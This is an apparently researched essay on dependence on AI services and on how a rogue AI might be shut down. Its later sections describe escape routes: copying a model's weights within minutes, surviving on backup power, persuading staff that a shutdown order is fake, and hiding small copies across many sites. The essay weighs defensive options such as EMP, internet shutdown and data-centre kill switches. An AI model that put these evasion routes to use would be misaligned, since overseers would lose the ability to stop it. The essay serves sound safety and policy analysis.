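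Neither company published an estimate of lost work. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares during earlier ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. This is good evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT to interpret news, since the timing of the outages had nothing to do with the shares. But postponing a trade for a few hours is a small loss, and the effects on hospital work or engineering may differ.

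### What doctors could do without AI

Short outages mostly test whether people have a substitute ready. In a longer one, people would have to do the work themselves, and two studies suggest they might not do it well.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

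The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be quite small.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first (1,382, counting those with AI), and busier doctors may hurry. The patients also differed, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but could not adjust for everything. A bigger problem is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the patients they examined *with* AI. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, so if nothing else had changed, that figure should have been above the first period's 28.4%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were working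 less carefully in general.

The gap between 25.3% and 22.4% in the second period might be an ordinary benefit of AI, so perhaps half of the six-point drop had nothing to do with lost skill. The cause of the rest is uncertain. Doctors who had done thousands of examinations would also be unlikely to lose much skill in three months. Their habits could have changed faster than that. For example, they may have scanned the screen less actively because they had got used to waiting for a marker. Active scanning would probably come back quickly during a long outage, whereas lost skill might not.

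### Programmers who never learned

New workers might never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

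The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill someone would need if code written by the AI broke during an outage. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

Scores seem to have depended a great deal on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or fix nearly everything scored below 40% on average. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. But the participants chose how to use it, and each group had only a few people. Perhaps the more curious programmers both asked better questions and learned more.

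The quiz also came right after about an hour of work with an unfamiliar tool. People who use a library every day for a year may learn it with or without AI. The experiment did not test how AI affects skills that people already have. Its random assignment still makes it stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, though on a narrower question.

The two effects would combine slowly. Suppose that after a hospital or software company adopts AI, no new employee learns to do the task alone, and that a fraction *a* of the staff leaves each year. The share who once knew how to do it is then:

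share = (1 − *a*)ᵗ

If 15% of the staff left each year, 85% of the staff would have the old skill after one year, 44% after five and 20% after ten, and even they would be out of practice. An employer that looked only at its first few years of outages would therefore be too optimistic about later ones.

### Hurried patches and the outages of November 2026

AI can also cause outages in systems that do not use it. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights across the country for the longest time in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack was involved.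 Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

A cluster like this can be coincidence, since large organisations often have outages and people look for a pattern when a few famous ones fail in the same week. But the Associated Press described one indirect connection. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people used to, so organisations are rushing to install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

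Installing a fix means changing a system that works. Careful engineers first try the change on a copy, then on a few real machines, and only then everywhere. This takes days, and an attacker who already knows about the flaw may need less. If each update has a chance *q* of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure from *n* updates is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each update has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious failure (an illustrative figure), an organisation that installs 100 updates a month has a 10% chance of a serious failure that month. At 500 updates the chance is 39%, and if haste also doubles the risk per update, it is 63%. Software makers can reduce the number of updates by putting many fixes into one, as Mozilla did with 271 fixes.

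The worst known failure of this sort, which did not involve AI, happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Since then, AI has increased the number of urgent fixes without increasing the number of people who can repair machines in person.

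This means that a society can become more exposed to AI-related outages even if none of its hospitals or banks adopts an AI service. The flaws are still worth fixing, because attackers have AI too.

### What makes a loss bearable

The speed of switching to a substitute matters most in the first hours after a withdrawal. Cosmic's customers hardly noticed the June withdrawal because the company could redirect their requests to a model that accepted the same instructions. Few organisations have tested such a switch, and a prompt or safety check that works well with one model may work badly with another.

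The Cloudflare failure took out two rival services through shared equipment, and a government can do the same through the law. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the US administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within weeks of the order to Anthropic, so a customer abroad who had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI might have gained little. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that an executive order of 2 June had described government vetting of new models as voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, argues that the administration's actions since then amount to a licensing system. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the government still had not published the framework and that nobody outside could say which models it covers, which makes it hard for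 customers to plan. Rivals might also lack the chips to serve everyone at once and have to ration access.

Downloadable models avoid most of these problems. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A hospital could run it on its own emergency power with no internet connection. It would be weaker than the best commercial models, and the hospital would need someone to install it, test it on real cases and keep it up to date. The strongest downloadable models need a server with several graphics cards, which would be too expensive for a village clinic but not for a large hospital.

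The same feature makes these models harder to stop if they are dangerous. The US government was able to have Fable 5 switched off within hours because Anthropic controlled every copy and obeyed the order. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 that way, because everyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. Dependence also makes governments' decisions harder. Within three days of the June order, security leaders publicly asked for the return of a model that had been in public use for only three days. If doctors and power companies had relied on it for ten years, the pressure to switch it back on would have been far greater, even if the danger had been real.

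### A hospital loses its triage AI

Hospital triage is a good test of these conditions because mistakes can kill people and the work never stops. A nurse at the entrance to the emergency department asks patients what is wrong, measures their pulse and blood pressure, and gives each an urgency level, often from one to five. Suppose an AI service listens to the conversation, suggests the level and writes the notes. Suppose also that one nurse can see 15 patients an hour with the AI and 10 without it, and that 12 arrive each hour. (These numbers are made up, and a real department is quieter at night.) Without the AI, the queue grows:

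extra patients waiting = (12 − 10) × hours

After an hour without the AI, two extra patients are waiting. Once the AI returns, the nurse can clear them in 40 minutes. The danger is in the first few minutes, if the nurse keeps looking at a frozen screen while someone with chest pain waits. A printed triage chart and a rule for when to stop waiting for the computer would remove most of this danger. A second AI service would be worth the trouble only if it took over automatically.

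After a day without extra staff, nearly 50 people would be waiting, so in a week-long outage the hospital has to bring in help. It needs an average of 1.2 nurses at the desk instead of one, which adds about 34 nurse-hours over the week, or roughly one full-time nurse. That is cheap for one hospital, but finding the nurse is much harder if every hospital in the region uses the same AI service and calls the same temporary staffing agencies on the same morning. By the second or third day, the hospital should be able to switch to a rival AI service or a local model if its managers have already approved and tested one. If they start on the first day of the outage, the legal and safety checks alone might take longer than a week.

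If the hospital loses its AI service for a year, it has time to change suppliers, so the danger is greatest when every comparable service is gone too. A technical fault is unlikely to cause that, but a war or a legal ban might. Local models would then be the best defence, as long as the ban did not cover them. Without local models, the outcome would depend on how well the nurses could do triage without AI. A hospital that had used AI for a year could return to manual triage with some refresher training. After ten years, by the rough estimate above, only a fifth of its nurses would ever have done triage without AI, and they would have to teach the rest while treating patients. During that time, more patients would be given the wrong urgency level, though nobody has good data on how many.

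| Length of the loss | Best substitute | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | Nurse with a printed chart | Noticing the failure and switching at once |
| A week | Extra nurses, then a tested second service | Whether neighbouring hospitals need the same help |
| A year | Local model, or retrained nurses | How many staff have ever worked without AI |

The hospital could maintain the skill by switching the AI off for one 12-hour shift a month. On the same assumptions, this would take only about two and a half extra nurse-hours. But if the AI is better than the nurses, patients on that shift would get worse care. A less risky method is to have nurses enter their own rating of each patient's urgency before they see the AI's suggestion. This takes a few seconds per patient and gives the hospital a running record of how well its nurses would do without the AI.

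## Shutting down infrastructure to stop a rogue AI

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 because it controlled every copy. There may be no company that can do the same to a rogue AI. People might then have to cut off something it needs to run, such as chips, electricity or network access.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with global effect, if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. Two of the options, setting off nuclear explosions to damage electronics and shutting down the internet, would exploit the fragility of infrastructure. Vermeer thinks neither is likely to work reliably.

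### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. One part of the pulse is slow and drives currents through power lines, much as a solar storm does. Vermeer focuses on the fast part, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can burn out the devices attached to them.

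The usual benchmark for the strongest fast pulse is 50,000 volts per metre. Across one centimetre of metal, that gives:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

An electromagnetic pulse can destroy small components, but only if the device gets the full pulse. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, so a centimetre of metal inside would pick up about 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and brick give less protection. Long cables collect more energy than short ones, while surge protectors block some of it. The damage also depends on which way each wire points, whether the device is on, and how well its maker protected it against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the overall effect without setting off a real pulse. Large data centres may be fairly well shielded, while most homes probably have less protection.

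The pulse is also much weaker further from the explosion. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field stays above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, roughly the area of South Korea. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the peak field levels off. For his rough global estimate, Vermeer supposes that the United States would need a strong pulse over a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

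150,000,000 km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

The tenth is only an example. Covering all the land would take at least 1,500 explosions, while hitting a few known data centres would take far fewer. The explosions would also have to be spread out in time, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse, and the gaps might give the AI a chance to react.

Vermeer argues that an EMP attack would make sense only if four assumptions held:

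1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the equipment the AI needs.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and a way to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold for a global attack. The third is especially doubtful, because people would lose electricity, telephones and computers when they needed them to fight the AI. An AI with shielded robots or stored copies might recover sooner than people did. Vermeer also assumes an AI that can already function without human maintainers, and wrecking the human economy would harm that kind of AI least. An AI that still needed human workers would suffer more, but people could weaken it by refusing to work, without destroying hospital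 equipment.

The fourth assumption is no easier to satisfy. A global EMP attack would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" to other governments, and it would cripple their infrastructure. The United States could warn them first, but they would have to believe the warning quickly, at a time when a rogue AI might be sending them false warnings.

### Turning off the internet

The internet has no central off switch. It is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and if one route disappears, traffic can often take another. The largest network companies could make most of the internet unreachable if they withdrew their routes together. But many of them are outside the United States, and Vermeer expects that a very capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

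Disabling the Domain Name System, the directory whose empty record caused the AWS outage of October 2025, seems an easier way to shut the internet down, but an AI could work around it. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the servers at the top of the directory. They have nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world, and other networks store recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also save the numeric addresses it needed in advance and write software that didn't depend on the directory. Vermeer calls the directory "a solution to a human problem." That goes a little too far, since the AWS outage showed that ordinary software depends on it too.

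Physically disconnecting everything would be harder still. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Large companies also have private links, and satellites would remain. Vermeer thinks a complete physical disconnection could not be done fast enough to be useful.

A partial shutdown could still slow the AI's spread. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, would take:

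16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

That is for a fast fibre connection; the same copy would take about 44 hours over a satellite link at 100 megabits per second. But existing copies could still coordinate over the satellite link, because short messages need very little capacity.

Shutting down the internet to gain this delay would seriously harm society. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that depend on it. Hospitals and utilities would also lose any AI services they used from distant data centres, so a shutdown becomes more harmful as dependence on AI grows.

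A shutdown also leaves every existing copy of the AI where it is. People would have to find and erase the copies without using the internet to organise the search, and a single missed copy could start spreading again once the network came back. A search of the world's computers might take months, and few governments could keep the internet off for that long.

Vermeer's third option is specialised AI that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt down its copies. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but it is speculative, and the specialised AI might itself escape control.

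### An AI at a few known sites

Vermeer leaves out cutting power to particular data centres and disconnecting their networks from the rest of the internet, because these measures are local and he was looking for global ones. He also excludes strikes on power plants and computing sites, which he thinks would be hard to carry out globally. He still says local measures are probably a critical part of any overall strategy. If the authorities knew where the AI was, he thinks they would do better to cut power to a group of data centres, or even a whole region, than to use an EMP.

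A rogue AI is much harder to stop when it runs at many sites. Suppose people have a 95% chance of finding and shutting down each copy before it spreads, and success at one site does not affect the chance at the others. The chance of stopping all *n* copies is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Copies at separate sites | Chance of stopping every copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

The 95% figure is made up, and real searches would not be independent, because the same method might find every copy or the same trick might hide them all. Stopping most of the copies would also help, since an AI reduced from twenty sites to one would have far less computing power and might need months to rebuild.

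An AI that draws more power is also easier to find. Only a limited number of sites can support a 100-megawatt training run, and the local utility knows about each of them. A copy running on one server with eight GPUs draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home electric car charger, and no utility would notice it.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Before shutting anything down, a government would have to decide that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that explored this problem. RAND ran it four times in 2025 with a total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers.

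In the first half, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the advisers learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

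The participants favored very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require immediate cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while working closely with it, so the participants considered it very important to identify the culprit quickly.

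The exercise can't be used to estimate how long that would take, because its designers wrote the week's delay into the story. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI. Real officials would not have that hint, so they might take longer to suspect an AI.

Participants did look for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. One was to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. This would save time, but it isn't free of regret if the data centre turns out to be clean and hospitals were using it. Let *p* be the chance that the site really is part of the attack, *D* the damage that isolating it would then prevent, and *C* the cost of isolating it. Isolation is worthwhile on average if:

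*pD* > *C*

If isolating a site would prevent $10 billion of damage and cost $100 million, officials should act once they think there is more than a 1% chance that the site is involved. If isolation would cost $2 billion because essential services depend on the site, they need to be more than 20% sure. Dependence on AI therefore delays the decision while officials wait for better evidence, which gives the rogue AI more time to spread.

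Many participants also doubted that the United States could carry out a targeted shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and started from the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the equipment, and some of it is made abroad. Participants suggested physical shutdown switches and manual backups, since an AI that had taken over a machine might ignore a command sent through the machine's software. One group pointed out that officials might not be able to trust their telephones either.

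### Electricity as a lever

There is a reasonable case for using electricity as a lever over AI. Ulrik Horn, a grid specialist who also works on AI safety, calls the grid "a powerful, current AI safety policy opportunity" because governments already regulate it heavily. He estimates that electricity makes up about a quarter of a data centre's cost, though the share is probably lower at AI sites, which have very expensive chips. Whatever the share, a data centre cannot run without electricity, which depends on substations that an AI cannot copy in minutes as it can its software. A site that uses hundreds of megawatts is also hard to hide.

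In an emergency, however, the shutdown has to be faster than the AI's escape.

| What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|
| An AI copies a 2-terabyte model over a fast fibre connection | 27 minutes |
| A cooperative company switches off its own model, as Anthropic did | Hours |
| A data centre cut off from the grid uses up its diesel | A day or two, or longer with deliveries |
| Officials learn that an AI is responsible, in the RAND exercise | A week |

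Copying the AI could take less than 27 minutes, because many data centres have connections ten times as fast. The AI would also need a computer elsewhere that could run the copy, and a company can slow the copying by limiting how much data may leave the site. Even so, opening a breaker at the substation would be a poor way to stop an AI trying to escape, because the batteries and generators that protect the data centre from blackouts would keep the AI running. Staff would have to disconnect the network first, then shut down the servers and make sure the backup power did not restart them.

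A shutdown requires people at the site who know the procedure and are willing to carry it out. If the AI persuaded them that the order was fake, or that the attempt to switch it off was the real attack, they could delay long enough for it to escape. Data centres that generate their own electricity from gas would be harder to cut off from outside, because a grid operator doesn't control their power supply. The authorities would have to stop the gas as well.

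So control over electricity is more useful before a crisis than during one. A new data centre often waits years for a grid connection, and during that time regulators could require its owner to install shutdown equipment, report major changes in how it uses its computers, and list the essential services that an interruption would harm. Regulators already impose similar conditions for other reasons. In Quebec, cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff must be able to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Two hours' notice is enough to help a strained grid, but a data centre would have to shut down much faster to stop an escaping AI.

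These requirements would do little about small copies hidden on ordinary computers or about data centres in other countries. They would also give governments a power they could misuse, for example by closing a data centre that hosted their critics.

### A British off switch

British MPs have proposed a law that deals with several of these problems. Alex Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, would let ministers obtain the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. This standard is easier to meet than proof, so the minister might not have to wait for investigators to finish. The government would have to report to Parliament within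 seven days.

The amendment would also require data centres to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. If ministers used their powers to close premises or switch off systems themselves, the owner could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. Members of several parties supported the amendment.

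In September 2026 the British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch." *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off." In BBC reporting quoted by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a government spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little, saying Britons would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US."

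This is a good argument against relying on a British switch, but a weaker one against having it, because a rogue AI might be using a data centre in Britain that the government would want to be able to close. The same power would be much more useful in the United States, where most of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone.

The British government has since sought different powers through its own amendment, proposed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections might reveal a dangerous AI before it escaped, which would be better than any shutdown,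 but they would not help staff stop one that had already escaped.

The emergency exercises in Sobel's amendment would be useful even without the new power. A data centre's owner could disconnect one building from the network on a quiet night, shut down its servers and time how long it took. The owner would also learn which hospitals rely on those servers.

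## How long AI will keep needing people

People can shut down a data centre partly because they work there. They would lose that advantage if AI could do without human labour. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead." In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

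Her definition requires equipment as well as ability, so an AI clever enough to run every power plant would not qualify while people still did the work. Cotra expects AI to take on that work soon after it is able to, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. To keep running, the AI would have to repair its power supply and buildings. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. Over longer periods it would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and protection against dangers such as solar storms.

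Timothy B. Lee, the technology journalist who debated Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee disagree less about intelligence than a reader might infer from these numbers. Cotra recalls Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but Lee doubts that it would have the necessary bodies.

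### What robots do today

Companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The table combines figures from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

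| Who counted | Area | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | China | More than 30,000 |
| A national industry group | China | More than 40,000 |

The group with the highest count did not explain its method. But even the lowest count is more than the whole of 2025.

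Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60% of Counterpoint's total went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Yang (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in all. By comparison, factories buy about 570,000 ordinary robotic arms a year.

Humanoid robots in factories mostly move and sort things. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, one moves parts from containers to trolleys, and the company admits it is slower than a person (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Agility Robotics has contracts to supply 1,000 of its newest robots at about $100,000 each per year (Black, *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, 2026). The most advanced systems can do complex tasks they have seen before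 but will probably fail at anything outside their training data, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Much of the industry behind AI is already highly automated without humanoid robots. In an advanced chip factory, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers between machines, yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but crews on site still repair the trucks and prepare the blasts. Solar farms and many hydroelectric plants need nobody on site on most days, while a nuclear plant employs several hundred people. The people still needed in all these places mostly do maintenance and deal with surprises, which robots are worst at.

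### Hands that wear out

Lee thinks robots' bodies are still far from good enough, and hands are his main example. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). A few robot hands have 27 separate movements, and some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but no robot hand combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. The tiny sensors also don't survive heavy use.

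The durability of robot hands is a serious problem in warehouses. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (Peng, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, a manager at a robot company says that some hands it bought broke after about 50 lifts of a 5-kilogram load. The manufacturer called this an extreme case and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles under load in tests. More typically, leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, according to a manager at another company, Geek+. A warehouse robot grasps 8,000 to 10,000 items a day, so these hands wear out in one to two months. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer but can't pick up everything a warehouse stocks.

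Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. The student-built robots that cook under remote control support her view, since they show that even cheap hardware can do more with a person controlling it than with today's software. Denain and Rivière also note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But better software won't stop motors from wearing out.

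How long a robot needs to last depends on how much work it takes to replace it. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a condition for robots that build robots to increase their own numbers:

P = (r ÷ δ) × e^(Ka) > 1

r is the number of new robots that each working robot makes in a year, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. The last factor lets productivity change as the stock of robots, a, grows, and K sets the strength of this effect. While robots are few, that factor is close to 1, so P is roughly the number of robots that each one makes in its lifetime. For the stock to grow, a robot that lasts ten years has to make just over one robot in that time, while one that lasts a month has to make them at a rate of more than twelve a year.

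Without people, robots would have to do all the mining, refining and chipmaking needed to make more robots. We can roughly estimate how much work this is from a robot's price. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000. If all of that paid for labour at $50,000 a year, making one robot would take two years of human work. A robot that worked at human speed around the clock would do about three years of human work in a year, so it would have to last eight months to replace itself, or 16 months if it worked at half that speed. If mass production cut the price to $10,000, as Todd thinks it could, 24 days at full speed would be enough.

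This estimate is crude and omits the labour needed to keep the AI's own power plants and chips going. But it supports the claim, made by a commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, that robots could replace factory workers even if they wore out after a year. Poor durability is a good reason to doubt that today's robots could sustain themselves, but it is only weak evidence that the problem will last for decades.

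### How fast factories could build robots

Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about small delivery robots from a company called Starship, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere but still haven't. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but the company needs years to build up its fleet. Lee therefore expects that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from one humanoid with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion that are affordable and easy to repair.

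Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production of humanoid robots could grow. In their scenario, humanoids become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so demand is enormous and money is no constraint. They assume that human managers and workers still run the factories, without help from robots or a superintelligent AI. An AI that could organise factories much better than people might therefore increase production faster than they estimated.

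Building the robot factories causes the first delay. With unlimited money, a new one takes 6 to 9 months in China. Elsewhere it usually takes two years or more, though an American company could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take the equivalent of about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

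The second constraint is a part called a reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study uses six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That would be the limit even if nobody else bought reducers. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold in a surge.

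| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | How likely |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if several waves of factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

Todd is much more optimistic. Based on the amount of material the car industry handles, he suggests the world could make a billion robots a year within about five years by converting factories, especially car plants. Denain and Rivière's estimate seems more reliable because they also accounted for parts and for the time needed to build factories.

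Even their lower figures would weaken Lee's argument. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which a few years of production at these rates would supply. Lee may well be right that a billion would take much longer. But slow manufacturing growth can explain only part of the gap between a forecast of ten years and one of fifty. Most of the gap depends on when robots become useful enough for the surge to begin, and the study assumes that date.

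Robots could speed up later growth by building more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. It tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots might double in number in about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking.

### What chip engineers never wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any manual.

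Cotra replies that AI companies could train their systems on this work before anyone disappeared, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that the profit would be so large, because a factory without people would save on salaries but might not make chips much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that American chip factories struggle to find trained staff. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suggested that the main obstacle might be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese know-how to America.

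Lee's thought experiment is strong evidence against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone before learning their jobs, as AI Impacts also argued. It is weaker evidence against gradual automation, because experts could still answer questions, correct mistakes and demonstrate repairs. Unlike a human apprentice, an AI could learn from thousands of them at once.

Trial and error is a less convincing answer for chips. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, and some mistakes show up only when technicians test the finished chip. An AI could run many experiments side by side, but if each attempt depended on the result of the last, it could make only about four a year. Know-how in less profitable trades may also be harder to collect. A chip factory depends on hundreds of suppliers of pumps, valves and chemicals, and nobody stands to make a billion dollars by automating the repair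 of one unusual pump. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do such jobs without special training.

### The last 1%

Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and people to keep the rest. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a task cheaply if someone puts a box of parts next to it. A robot that can walk over and fetch the box costs far more to build. Ben Armstrong of MIT says humanoid robots can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", Carscoops reports, and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

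The leftover tasks are also spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee thinks such cases would add up to far more than a few thousand people.

Cotra expects AI to become able to do the last tasks that need people at around the same time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time with specialised software, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because companies trained them on a very wide range of text. She thinks training on a wide range of physical tasks could do the same for robots. In one small sign of this, a model from Physical Intelligence nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although nobody had trained it for that task. But robots would have to be more reliable than that to work in a power station, and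 there is no supply of physical training data comparable to the text on the internet.

Growth also works against automation. Suppose AI now needs the work of 30 million people, engineers automate a fraction f of it, and the industry becomes G times larger:

people needed = 30 million × G × (1 − f)

| Share of work automated | People needed at today's size | People needed at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|
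| 0% | 30 million | 300 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Even automating 99% of the work could leave millions of people in essential jobs. The number of people needed also depends on the number of sites. An online map by Globaia marks about 400 sites that AI hardware depends on. Keeping only two people on duty at each site at all times, with five crews to cover the shifts, would take 4,000 people, and the real supply chain has many more sites. To get by with a few thousand people, the AI would have to run most sites with nobody there.

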